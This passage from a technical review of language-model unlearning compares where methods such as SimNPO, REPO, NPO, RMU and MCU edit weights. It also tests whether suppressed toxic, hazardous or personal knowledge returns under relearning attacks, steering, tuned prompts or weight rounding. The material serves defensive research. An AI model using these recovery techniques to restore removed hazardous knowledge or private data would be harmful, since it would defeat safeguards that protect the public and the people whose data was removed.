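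The calculation assumes that the MLP's input stays the same, and it doesn't rule out damage on other text. But Lee, Hwang and colleagues tested the idea directly by training each set of vectors to make the MLP outputs match the ideal model's, layer by layer. The random vectors did this about as well as the planted ones.

The experiment covers only MLP value vectors, not attention. Knowledge that a model learns in ordinary training may also behave differently from facts inserted into a fixed tenth of those vectors.

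### LACUNA: personal data in known weights

Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues, in *LACUNA* (July 2026), reach a more favourable view of localisation. They planted personal data about 1,200 invented people in OLMo 2 1B and OLMo 3 7B. They divided these people into six groups and gave each group its own random 5 per cent of the eligible weights. Training on text about someone in a group could change only that group's weights, while training on general text could change all the weights. Three groups then formed the forget set and the other three the retain set.

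Nearly all of the model's weights were eligible, except the embeddings and the last two blocks. The eligible weights therefore included the attention key and value matrices as well as the MLP weights, but the results don't separate the two.

Boglioni and colleagues use the AUC (area under the ROC curve) to measure whether unlearning changes the right weights. This is the probability that a randomly chosen weight from the forget groups scores higher than a randomly chosen weight from elsewhere. A weight's score reflects how much, or in which direction, unlearning moved it. An AUC of 0.5 is chance level. They tried several scores for each method and kept the most favourable.

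One experiment compared SimNPO, MemFlex and AlphaEdit (which rewrites MLP weights) with an "oracle" that could change only the forget groups' weights. The oracle used gradient difference as its loss. The table shows the results for email addresses in the 1B model.

| | SimNPO | Oracle | MemFlex | AlphaEdit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.515 | 0.915 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| Forget set, tokens still correct | 17.7% | 1.6% | 36.8% | 63.2% |
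| Retain set, tokens still correct | 100% | 100% | 98.0% | 58.8% |
| Change in MMLU, percentage points | −1.8 | −1.2 | −1.5 | +0.1 |

SimNPO suppressed most of the data, although its edits landed on the planted weights barely more often than chance. The oracle edited only the planted weights, but its score is still below 1. That would happen if about 17 per cent of those weights didn't move at all, since a tie counts as half. In the 7B model, SimNPO lowered MMLU by 25 to 31 points, depending on the type of data, while the oracle never lowered it by more than 1.5.

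Boglioni and colleagues then tried to recover the forgotten data by fine-tuning each unlearned model on other people's personal data. They counted how many of 100 forgotten people had details leak at least once in 200 attempts. For email addresses, the oracle leaked least, followed by SimNPO, while MemFlex and AlphaEdit leaked a lot. For phone numbers and driver's licences, SimNPO and the oracle were equally resistant. MemFlex, whose AUC was no better than chance, leaked no phone numbers in the 7B model.

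This is limited evidence that editing the right weights makes forgetting last, because the oracle and SimNPO differ in their loss as well as in the weights they edit. Boglioni and colleagues do not report running gradient difference on the same number of randomly chosen weights, the kind of control that made Lee, Hwang and colleagues' experiment informative. The two methods also balanced forgetting and retaining differently. In the 1B model, the forget loss counted 300 times as much as the retain loss in SimNPO, but only five times as much in the oracle.

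The email result could also reflect how much each method had forgotten before the attack. SimNPO still got 17.7 per cent of the email tokens right, against 1.6 per cent for the oracle. For driver's licences, where the two were equally resistant, both got less than 1 per cent right. However, leftover knowledge doesn't always lead to a leak. In the 7B model, MemFlex still got about 10 per cent of the phone number tokens right but leaked no phone numbers.

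The attack was mild because it reused a procedure that trains small adapters in the last two blocks, which had never held the planted data. Attacking all the weights would be a harder test of what the earlier layers still contain.

### The best place to edit may not be where the knowledge is

Knowing exactly where a model stores a fact might not show where to edit. Qian, Hong and colleagues planted invented facts in Qwen2.5 7B through either a LoRA adapter or the model's own weights (*Storage Is Not Strategy*, September 2026). A storage score identified the right route almost perfectly (AUC 0.981). They then unlearned the facts with NPO through each route, training about six million weights each time. The adapter was the better place to edit for 35 of the 36 targets, and the better place to edit was where the fact was stored for only 17.

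The 17 matches mostly follow from the adapter's success, even though the result looks like chance. If Qian and colleagues planted 18 facts by each route, and the one exception was a fact stored in the adapter, there would be 17 matches. The experiment therefore shows that one kind of weight can be easier to edit wherever the knowledge is stored, but not that location is irrelevant among weights of the same kind.

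Qian and colleagues propose choosing weights by the predicted effect of the edit. Let u_g be the part of the unlearning gradient that falls on a group of weights g, so that a small training step moves the group along −u_g. For a test loss ℓ_q, the predicted effect of the step is

e_q = −∇_g ℓ_q · u_g

which is positive if the step raises the loss. They calculate this on forget examples (F), retain examples (R), other behaviour that needs protection (P) and neutral text (N). The Intervention Score is

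s(g) = ( e_F − max(e_R, e_P, 0) ) / ( |e_N| + ε )

where ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. Suppose group A has e_F = 0.8 and e_R = 0.6, while group B has e_F = 0.5 and e_R = 0.1. If e_P is zero and e_N is 0.1 for both, A scores about 2 and B about 4. Group A has more effect on the target, but B does less damage per unit of forgetting.

The score used to choose which weights to edit depends on the unlearning loss. On TOFU, the groups chosen for NPO and SimNPO shared only about a quarter of their members. A map of where the model stores the knowledge would be the same for both losses.

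### Random selection on TOFU and LACUNA

Qian and colleagues also compared random selection with nine methods for choosing which MLP value vectors to edit. They scored each method by its gain in forgetting minus its damage to other abilities. On TOFU, random selection beat seven of the nine under both NPO and SimNPO. The Intervention Score beat random selection by less than 0.003, whereas it beat WAGLE, which came last, by 0.13 under NPO and 0.29 under SimNPO. This supports Lee, Hwang and colleagues' result on models that learned the facts through ordinary fine-tuning.

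On the 7B LACUNA model, random selection did badly:

| Selection of value vectors | NPO | SimNPO |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 5.11 | 1.04 |
| Storage score | 5.84 | 1.49 |
| WAGLE | 6.25 | 1.47 |
| MemFlex | 6.37 | 1.75 |
| Projected Causal | 6.54 | 1.33 |

This result does not supply the missing evidence for localisation, because LACUNA scatters the planted weights at random. Outside the last two blocks, every value vector contains about the same share of them, roughly 15 per cent for the forget set, so no choice of whole vectors can target the planted weights. The better selections must have gained their advantage in another way, perhaps by choosing neurons that are more active on personal data.

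The rankings also change with the loss. Projected Causal came first of the ten under NPO and eighth under SimNPO. Under gradient difference, it scored 109.7, while Qian and colleagues' full method, which can also swap some of the chosen vectors late in training, scored 102.6. Four other selection methods also beat the full method. Most of the deficit came from a single type of data, birth cities, and a rerun with new random seeds reversed one of the closest comparisons. This comparison under gradient difference did not include random selection. At present, no selection rule can be recommended for every loss and dataset.

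### Changes that forgetting does not need

One can also edit freely and then undo the unnecessary changes. *Not Every Change Is Necessary* (Chen, Gong and colleagues, October 2026) calls the reversible part of the edit *recoverable drift*. Its method first edits attention and MLP weights in three neighbouring layers to weaken the target knowledge. It then trains the model to match the original model's outputs on unrelated text, while limiting how much of the target knowledge can return.

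The limit uses pairs of questions that differ only in whether they ask for the target fact. For each pair, the method measures how much higher the answer's average log-probability per token is under the question that asks for the fact. This difference must stay at least log 2 below its original value, so the factor by which that question raises the probability of each answer token must fall by at least half on average.

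In Llama 3.1 8B, the results were:

| | Hazardous questions, accuracy | MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 60.0% | 68.4% |
| Edits only | 29.2% | 57.9% |
| Edits, then recovery with the limit | 29.0% | 63.8% |
| Edits, then recovery without the limit | 44.6% | 64.8% |

Recovery restored more than half of the lost general knowledge without bringing back the hazardous knowledge. Removing the limit raised MMLU by only one more point and brought back half of the hazardous knowledge. Chen, Gong and colleagues also applied a recovery step to models unlearned with other methods. It generally moved the hidden states back towards those of the original model and left forgetting much the same, although the gains in general ability varied. Some of the activation change that unlearning causes may therefore be unnecessary for forgetting.

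Chen, Gong and colleagues also tried editing only attention or only the MLP, followed by the same recovery step. Editing only the MLP gave 33.4 per cent accuracy on hazardous questions and 59.1 per cent on MMLU, while editing only attention gave 36.7 and 60.8 per cent. Editing attention first, then recalculating the MLP edit for its new input, gave lower accuracy on hazardous questions and higher accuracy on MMLU than editing either part alone. The attention edits weren't limited to the key and value matrices, so these results don't show what those matrices contribute.

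### Choosing directions instead of weights

A null-space edit protects other knowledge by restricting which inputs the edit responds to. UUE, an untargeted method from *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026), places a small matrix U after the MLP in selected layers. U starts as the identity, so at first it changes nothing. If the columns of H_R are the MLP outputs for retained text, an update E leaves those outputs unchanged when E H_R = 0.

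Real text rarely leaves any direction completely unused, so UUE settles for directions that retained text barely uses. It finds the eigenvectors of H_R H_Rᵀ with eigenvalues below a threshold γ (unrelated to WAGLE's γ) and builds a matrix N that projects onto them. Requiring E = EN then guarantees that

‖E H_R‖ ≤ √γ ‖E‖

For example, suppose all retained outputs lie along (1, 0), and an output for the forget set is (3, 1). The projection keeps only the second coordinate, so the edit's effect depends on the 1 but not on the 3. If the forget output were (3, 0), no permitted edit could change it.

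Within this limit, UUE chooses the update that minimises

‖(U + E) H_F + A_F‖² + λ‖E‖²

Here H_F holds the MLP outputs for the forget set, and A_F holds the same outputs adjusted to make the original answers more likely. The loss pushes the edited outputs towards −A_F. Minimising this loss has an exact solution, so the final update needs no gradient descent.

Wang and colleagues tested UUE by using it to remove knowledge of two TOFU authors from Phi-1.5, a model with 1.3 billion parameters. Word overlap with the correct answers fell from 0.95 to 0.32 on the forget set and only from 0.929 to 0.923 on the retain set. With NPO, overlap on the forget set was still 0.70. Removing the projection made retention much worse and didn't improve forgetting. With ten authors to forget, however, forget quality was only about 0.0000003, which means the edited model was far from matching a retrained one.

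The position of the edit mattered as well. The table compares three ranges of six layers with all other settings fixed.

| Layers edited | Overlap, forget set | Overlap, retain set | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–6 | 0.39 | 0.67 | 0.458 |
| 10–15 | 0.32 | 0.92 | 0.520 |
| 18–23 | 0.66 | 0.92 | 0.517 |

Null-space protection depends on forgotten and retained text producing activations in different directions. AlphaEdit also relies on this difference, but in LACUNA it couldn't separate the two sets of text. Boglioni and colleagues attribute this to overlapping activations, since both sets consisted of questions and answers in the same format.

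### Why the results disagree

The experiments disagree partly because they let the editor choose different things. A random tenth of Llama's value vectors includes about 1,400 in every layer, so Lee, Hwang and colleagues tested which value vectors to edit within layers. Their design can't show whether some layers are better to edit than others. Guo and colleagues' results concern whole components, and Wang and colleagues' comparison of layers also suggests that depth matters. The choice of value vectors within a layer may therefore matter little, even if the choice of layer is important.

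The way the knowledge entered the model matters too. Lee, Hwang and colleagues planted facts in a short round of fine-tuning, while LACUNA used billions of tokens and mixed the personal data with general text. Both methods create a boundary that ordinary training doesn't. Boglioni and colleagues found that models failed to memorise the data properly when each group had only 1 or 2 per cent of the weights. They acknowledge that memory in ordinary models may not be very localised. If it isn't, there would be no small set of weights for a selection method to find.

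The experiments also used different measures of success. Lee, Hwang and colleagues measured the trade-off between forgetting and retention, whereas Guo and colleagues and Boglioni and colleagues also tried to recover the forgotten knowledge. Suppose a planted neuron adds 1.0 along a direction that promotes the forgotten answer. Editing that neuron can reduce its contribution to zero. Editing other neurons can produce the same output by adding −1.0, which cancels the original 1.0 but doesn't remove it. If later fine-tuning halves the activations of those other neurons, half of the original signal returns. The model whose planted neuron was edited has no signal to recover.

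This would explain how trade-offs can be equal while resistance to recovery differs, but nobody seems to have tested it directly. Lee, Hwang and colleagues' models would suit such a test because the two versions have similar trade-offs and differ only in which value vectors the unlearning changed.

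## Does the suppression last?

The suppression often fades, at least partly. Sepahvand and colleagues fine-tuned detoxified versions of GPT-2 medium on ten toxic examples. The models detoxified with DPO and NPO lost about half of their improvement on prompts that tend to elicit toxic text, while the REPO model lost a little under a third.

### What quiet neurons leave open

A neuron silenced by unlearning keeps its value vector, so it can promote the same words again if later training shifts the residual stream back. The same shift wouldn't have this effect in a model that never learned the target, because the neuron's value vector wouldn't promote those words. Both models can have equally low activations, so measuring activations can't distinguish them.

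Recovery tests measure how easily the suppressed behaviour comes back. Some alter the prompt or the activations but not the weights, while relearning tests train the model a little further. Relearning matters most for models with public weights, since anyone can fine-tune them and a user could undo the unlearning by accident. The two kinds of test can give different results. In *Unlearning Isn't Deletion* (2025), a six-billion-parameter Yi model unlearned with gradient ascent regained the forgotten material after further training, but not through altered prompts, examples in the prompt or rounding of the weights.

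A higher score after fine-tuning may also mean that the model has learned the material again. The best control is a retrained model that goes through the same fine-tuning. *Distance Is Not Enough* (Chen, Hsieh and colleagues, 2026) made this comparison on TOFU with Llama 3.2 3B. After NPO, the model's extraction strength was 0.08, and training on a mix of forgotten and retained examples raised it to 0.28. The same training raised the retrained model's score only from 0.06 to 0.08, so new learning explains about a tenth of NPO's rise. Researchers can also fine-tune on some of the forgotten facts and test on others, or fine-tune on other people's data, as in the LACUNA experiments.

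### REPO, DPO and NPO after further fine-tuning

The table gives toxicity before and after fine-tuning on ten toxic examples, averaged over three runs with different examples.

| | Original model | REPO | NPO | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 medium, elicitation prompts | 0.513 | 0.206 → 0.294 | 0.230 → 0.377 | 0.224 → 0.357 |
| GPT-2 medium, paired data | 0.281 | 0.116 → 0.169 | 0.143 → 0.202 | 0.144 → 0.200 |
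| Gemma 2B, elicitation prompts | 0.486 | 0.215 → 0.257 | 0.439 → 0.461 | 0.244 → 0.304 |
| Gemma 2B, paired data | 0.208 | 0.083 → 0.108 | 0.247 → 0.255 | 0.146 → 0.169 |

REPO ends with the lowest toxicity in every row, but its toxicity doesn't always rise the least. On the elicitation prompts, GPT-2 medium's toxicity rose by 0.088 with REPO, 0.147 with NPO and 0.133 with DPO. On the paired data, the rises were nearly equal, at 0.053, 0.059 and 0.056, so REPO's lead there comes mostly from its lower starting point. In Gemma, toxicity rose least with NPO on both sets of prompts, but NPO had hardly reduced it in the first place, so there was little reduction to reverse.

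Some of the rise may be new learning. After the same fine-tuning, the circuit-breaker version of GPT-2 medium went from 0.332 to 0.678 on the elicitation prompts, above the original model's 0.513. RMU also ended above the original level in Gemma. These models evidently learned more toxicity from the ten examples than they had lost. No retrained model exists for toxicity, but fine-tuning the original model on the same ten examples would show how much toxicity the examples add by themselves. Sepahvand and colleagues don't report this control.

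The text of their paper understates the recovery. It gives REPO's toxicity in GPT-2 medium as 0.119 "on forget samples", but the table lists that figure under fine-tuning on harmless text. Fine-tuning on harmless text raised this model's toxicity on the elicitation prompts very little, by 0.001 after REPO, 0.015 after NPO and 0.013 after DPO. One likely reason is that the harmless continuations are GPT-2's own most likely output. If the model still predicts them well, training on them should hardly change its weights.

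For DPO in Gemma, the table for this test lists identical results for toxic and harmless fine-tuning on both sets of prompts, which looks like a copying error. The number of harmless examples is also given as 1,000 in the main text but 100 in the appendix.

Two other tests did not change the weights. The first removed the average shift in hidden states, as described earlier. REPO gave little advantage in GPT-2 medium, where its toxicity rose from 0.206 to 0.308, slightly more than DPO's. REPO's effect in this model therefore also depends partly on a common shift, although its loss is designed for erasure. In Gemma, the same test barely raised REPO's toxicity. The second test used prompts that a search algorithm had tuned against each model, and REPO had its clearest advantage here. Toxicity in GPT-2 medium was 0.208 with REPO, 0.347 with NPO and 0.660 with DPO.

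### Does moving the weights further help?

REPO changed the weights more than DPO and NPO did, and Sepahvand and colleagues suggest that this helps explain its durability. They cite *From Dormant to Deleted* (Siddiqui, Weller and colleagues, 2025), which shares two authors with their paper. That study used small image classifiers, which take little compute to retrain.

In their main experiment, Siddiqui and colleagues used 500 unusual pictures of aeroplanes as the forget set. A model trained without these pictures recognised fewer than half of them, and several unlearning methods brought accuracy down to about that level. After fine-tuning on only the other images, accuracy on the forget set rose to nearly 100 per cent for some methods, but did not change for the model trained without those pictures. Accuracy generally recovered less with methods that had moved the weights further from the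 original.

To go beyond this correlation, the researchers designed methods that push the weights away from their old values. One adds random noise to every weight and then trains on the retained images, and another adds a term to the loss that rewards distance from the old weights. Both produced models that resisted relearning much better than those from existing methods. A third method, which created a region of high loss between the old and new weights without moving the weights as far, gave less protection. The most durable models also had the lowest accuracy on new images.

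These interventions are better evidence of a causal link than the correlation, but they change more than distance. Noise damages information throughout the network, and training on the retained images rebuilds only what the model needs for those images. Distance alone can't protect a model. Reordering the neurons in an MLP, while keeping each key with its value, moves the weights a long way but leaves the model's outputs unchanged, and fine-tuning would bring forgotten knowledge back just as quickly.

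In language models too, the distance that unlearning moves the weights is a weak guide to how much the model later recovers. In the Llama 3.2 3B experiments by Chen, Hsieh and colleagues, NPO and RMU moved the weights almost equally far, by 1.51 and 1.49, but after training on forgotten and retained examples, extraction strength was 0.28 for NPO and 0.76 for RMU. An existing pruning method, which sets selected weights to zero, moved the weights by 192, yet the model still recovered to 0.44. Across 30 models, the correlation between distance and recovery was −0.36, and it shrank to −0.10 without the pruning method that Chen, Hsieh and colleagues designed.

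They propose that durability depends on which weights move. The gradient for a weight W_ij contains the activation x_j of its input, so fine-tuning can't move a weight whose input is zero on the training text. An edit to weights that only forgotten material uses should therefore survive fine-tuning on other text. To measure this, they give each weight a score for its importance to each kind of text (leaving out a small constant that prevents division by zero):

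F_ij = |W_ij| · x_j^f / x_j^r, and R_ij = |W_ij| · x_j^r / x_j^f

Here x_j^f and x_j^r are the typical sizes of input j on forget and retain examples. If D holds the squared change in every weight, their forget–retain alignment gap is

FRAG = cos(F, D) − cos(R, D)

If an input is four times as active on forget examples as on retain examples, a weight of size 0.1 on that input has F = 0.4 and R = 0.025. Changing it therefore raises FRAG more than changing a weight of the same size whose input is equally active on both. Higher FRAG went with less recovery, with a correlation of −0.78, or −0.74 when the paper's own pruning method was excluded.

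However, FRAG seems to be little use for comparing methods like NPO. Chen, Hsieh and colleagues acknowledge that it separates pruning from ordinary training much better than it ranks trained models. Within that group, their averages even link higher FRAG with more recovery, the opposite of what it should indicate. RMU has the highest FRAG of the four gradient-based methods in both Llama models and the most recovery, while NPO has the lowest or joint lowest FRAG and the least recovery. Their pruning method did limit recovery, with one version rising only from 0.09 to 0.20, but it scored 0.56 for usefulness, compared with 0.66 for NPO.

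DPO changes the weights very little, so further training could easily restore the original ones, but it won't necessarily do so. If the later fine-tuning texts never produce the inputs that a small edit acts on, that edit could last, while a large edit whose inputs appear in every text could disappear quickly.

Rounding is a more direct risk for small edits. If unlearning moves a weight from 0.0312 to 0.0316 and the weights are then rounded to the nearest 0.01, both values become 0.03 and the edit is lost. Siddiqui and colleagues suggest that this is why lower precision has restored forgotten knowledge in some language models. Lower precision didn't restore it in their image classifiers, where unlearning presumably moved the weights further relative to the rounding steps.

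### Shared directions come back first

Another explanation concerns the directions in which hidden states move. In *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*, Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026) recorded the MLP outputs of Llama 3.1 8B on the forget set and computed their principal components, the separate directions along which the outputs vary. A few *dominant components* account for most of the variation, and many *minor components* account for the rest.

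For each component v_k, they measured how much of the change from unlearning a relearning test reversed:

recovery_k = ⟨h_u − h_r, v_k⟩ / ⟨h_u − h_o, v_k⟩

The states h_o, h_u and h_r come from the original, unlearned and relearned models. Recovery along a component is the share of the change from unlearning that relearning reverses. If unlearning lowers the value from 10 to 4 and relearning raises it to 9.4, the recovery is 5.4/6, or 90 per cent. Gradient ascent, NPO and RMU all changed mainly the dominant components, and relearning reversed these changes far more completely than the changes in minor components. The figures for minor components are less reliable because unlearning hardly changed them, so the recovery formula divides by a number close to zero.

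A simplified theory, which treats the model as linear near its original weights, gives

recovery_k ≈ 1 − exp(−c σ_k² T)

where σ_k² is the variance along the component, T is the number of relearning steps and c is a constant. If c σ_k² T is 3 for a dominant component, relearning reverses 95 per cent of the change. For a component with a hundredth of the variance, it reverses only 3 per cent in the same time. The theory assumes that the forget set and the relearning data have the same dominant components. This is plausible because these components carry features common to many texts, so training on a few examples can restore them for the rest.

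DPO's learned offset in GPT-2 may be vulnerable for the same reason. A shift that is similar across prompts can silence neurons in many contexts, but reversing it on a few prompts could reactivate them just as widely. Xiao and colleagues did not test DPO or REPO, so this is a conjecture.

Their remedy, minor component unlearning (MCU), subtracts the dominant part of each hidden state before computing the loss:

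P(h) = h − Σ_k ⟨h, v_k⟩ v_k

The sum covers the average direction and the largest principal components, 32 directions in total for cybersecurity and eight for biology, so the loss can reward changes only in what remains. The experiments added MCU to RMU and to MLP Breaking, which pushes MLP outputs on forget text towards being perpendicular to the original outputs. They also combined MCU with CIR, an existing method that removes dominant directions from the weight updates. The relearning test trained each model on 80 per cent of the forget set and measured accuracy on the rest, where guessing gives about 25 per cent.

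| | Cybersecurity, before → after relearning | Biology, before → after relearning |
|---|---|---|
| Original model, no unlearning | 57.6 | 64.0 |
| NPO | 23.9 → 57.1 | 25.9 → 66.7 |
| MLP Breaking | 27.3 → 55.8 | 29.9 → 58.8 |
| MLP Breaking + MCU | 26.0 → 52.0 | 29.1 → 57.5 |
| MLP Breaking + CIR | 20.2 → 37.2 | 22.1 → 29.7 |
| MLP Breaking + CIR + MCU | 25.9 → 31.6 | 22.8 → 26.4 |
| MLP Breaking + CIR + SAM | 26.2 → 28.5 | 25.9 → 31.4 |

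NPO's suppression disappeared almost completely. MCU helped only slightly by itself, and most of the improvement came from CIR. Adding MCU to CIR brought a further gain, which persisted when Xiao and colleagues compared models that had nearly equal accuracy before relearning. In that comparison, cybersecurity accuracy after relearning was 32.6 per cent with MCU and 38.9 per cent without it.

When 32 random directions were removed instead of the dominant ones, cybersecurity accuracy recovered to 37.6 per cent rather than 31.6 per cent. This supports the idea that the dominant directions matter, but it doesn't show that MCU is the best way to avoid them. SAM, a technique that looks for weights where small changes barely affect the loss, did better than MCU on cybersecurity when combined with CIR, but worse on biology.

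### Activation fragmentation

*The Geometry of Ignorance* (Peleg, Alsheich and colleagues, 2026) tries to predict recovery without testing for it, by measuring how consistently a model represents a concept. The method takes questions and answers about Harry Potter, replaces his name with an invented one such as Alex Ryden, and subtracts the altered text's hidden state from the original's. These differences should point in similar directions if the model encodes knowledge of the character, and scatter if it doesn't. The paper calls this scattering *activation fragmentation*.

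One measure of fragmentation splits the differences into ten batches, averages each batch, scales the averages to length 1 and takes the mean squared distance between them. The result is 0 if all the averages point the same way and 2 if they are perpendicular. Harry Potter was less fragmented than the invented TOFU authors in all ten models tested, but the size of the gap depends heavily on how it is measured. The standardised effect was 18.9 at the most favourable layers, 3.0 at a fixed depth and 0.7 in a separate check of batch sizes.

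Peleg and colleagues then applied gradient ascent, DPO, two versions of NPO, and RMU to three models with seven or eight billion parameters. The targets were Harry Potter, Star Wars and Shakespeare. They report that DPO and gradient ascent left the geometry of the concept largely intact, while RMU changed it more noticeably without erasing it. Their summary of this contrast doesn't cover NPO, but NPO's loss also acts on output probabilities, so a result similar to that of DPO and gradient ascent would not be surprising.

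Knowledge was not always easy to recover when the geometry was intact. The steering test pushes the hidden states towards the concept, and only gradient ascent consistently resisted it in all three models. In Llama 3 8B, however, specially tuned prompts recovered nothing after any of the methods, including DPO and NPO.

Greater fragmentation was correlated with less recovery from examples in the prompt (−0.51) but more recovery from steering (0.48, using a related measure). Peleg and colleagues suggest, but haven't tested, that examples in the prompt need one coherent direction, whereas steering can use many scattered ones. Recovery from examples in the prompt was close to zero for every unlearning method, so the first correlation is based on very small differences between models. None of these tests involved further training, so they don't show whether fragmentation predicts relearning.

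### TRIAGE

Ataee and Triantafillou (2026), in *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE*, ask instead how far the effects of unlearning spread. For each weight θᵢ and a set of texts C, they calculate the average squared gradient of the prediction loss:

Fᵢ(C) = average over C of (∂L/∂θᵢ)²

This value measures how sensitive the model's predictions on a set of texts are to a given weight. The values are compared before and after unlearning on the forget set, on neighbouring knowledge that the model should keep, and on general text. The weights include the attention key and value matrices as well as the MLP, but the result is a single percentage for all of them.

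TRIAGE then assigns each unlearned model to one of four classes:

- *no-op*, if sensitivity changed by less than 1.5 per cent on all three sets
- *globally destructive*, if it changed on general text at least three quarters as much as on the more affected of the other two sets
- *partially localised*, if it changed more on the forget set than on neighbouring knowledge
- *collateral dominant*, if it changed at least as much on neighbouring knowledge

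Ataee and Triantafillou tested 12 methods, including DPO and NPO. When they removed hazardous knowledge from Llama 3.1 8B, three methods had no effect and only RMU was partially localised. The effects of DPO and NPO spread well beyond the target.

The boundary between the better and worse classes is blurred. RMU changed sensitivity by 7.05 per cent on the forget set and 6.04 per cent (±1.19 points) on neighbouring knowledge. For Adaptive RMU, a variant, the changes were 6.43 and 6.62 per cent, which made it collateral dominant. Methods also changed class between models and benchmarks.

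Ataee and Triantafillou point out that a large shift in sensitivity doesn't prove that the knowledge was removed. A broad shift may even be a sign that the suppression is fragile. If DPO and NPO act through weights that the model also uses for neighbouring knowledge or general text, ordinary fine-tuning on such text can move those weights again.
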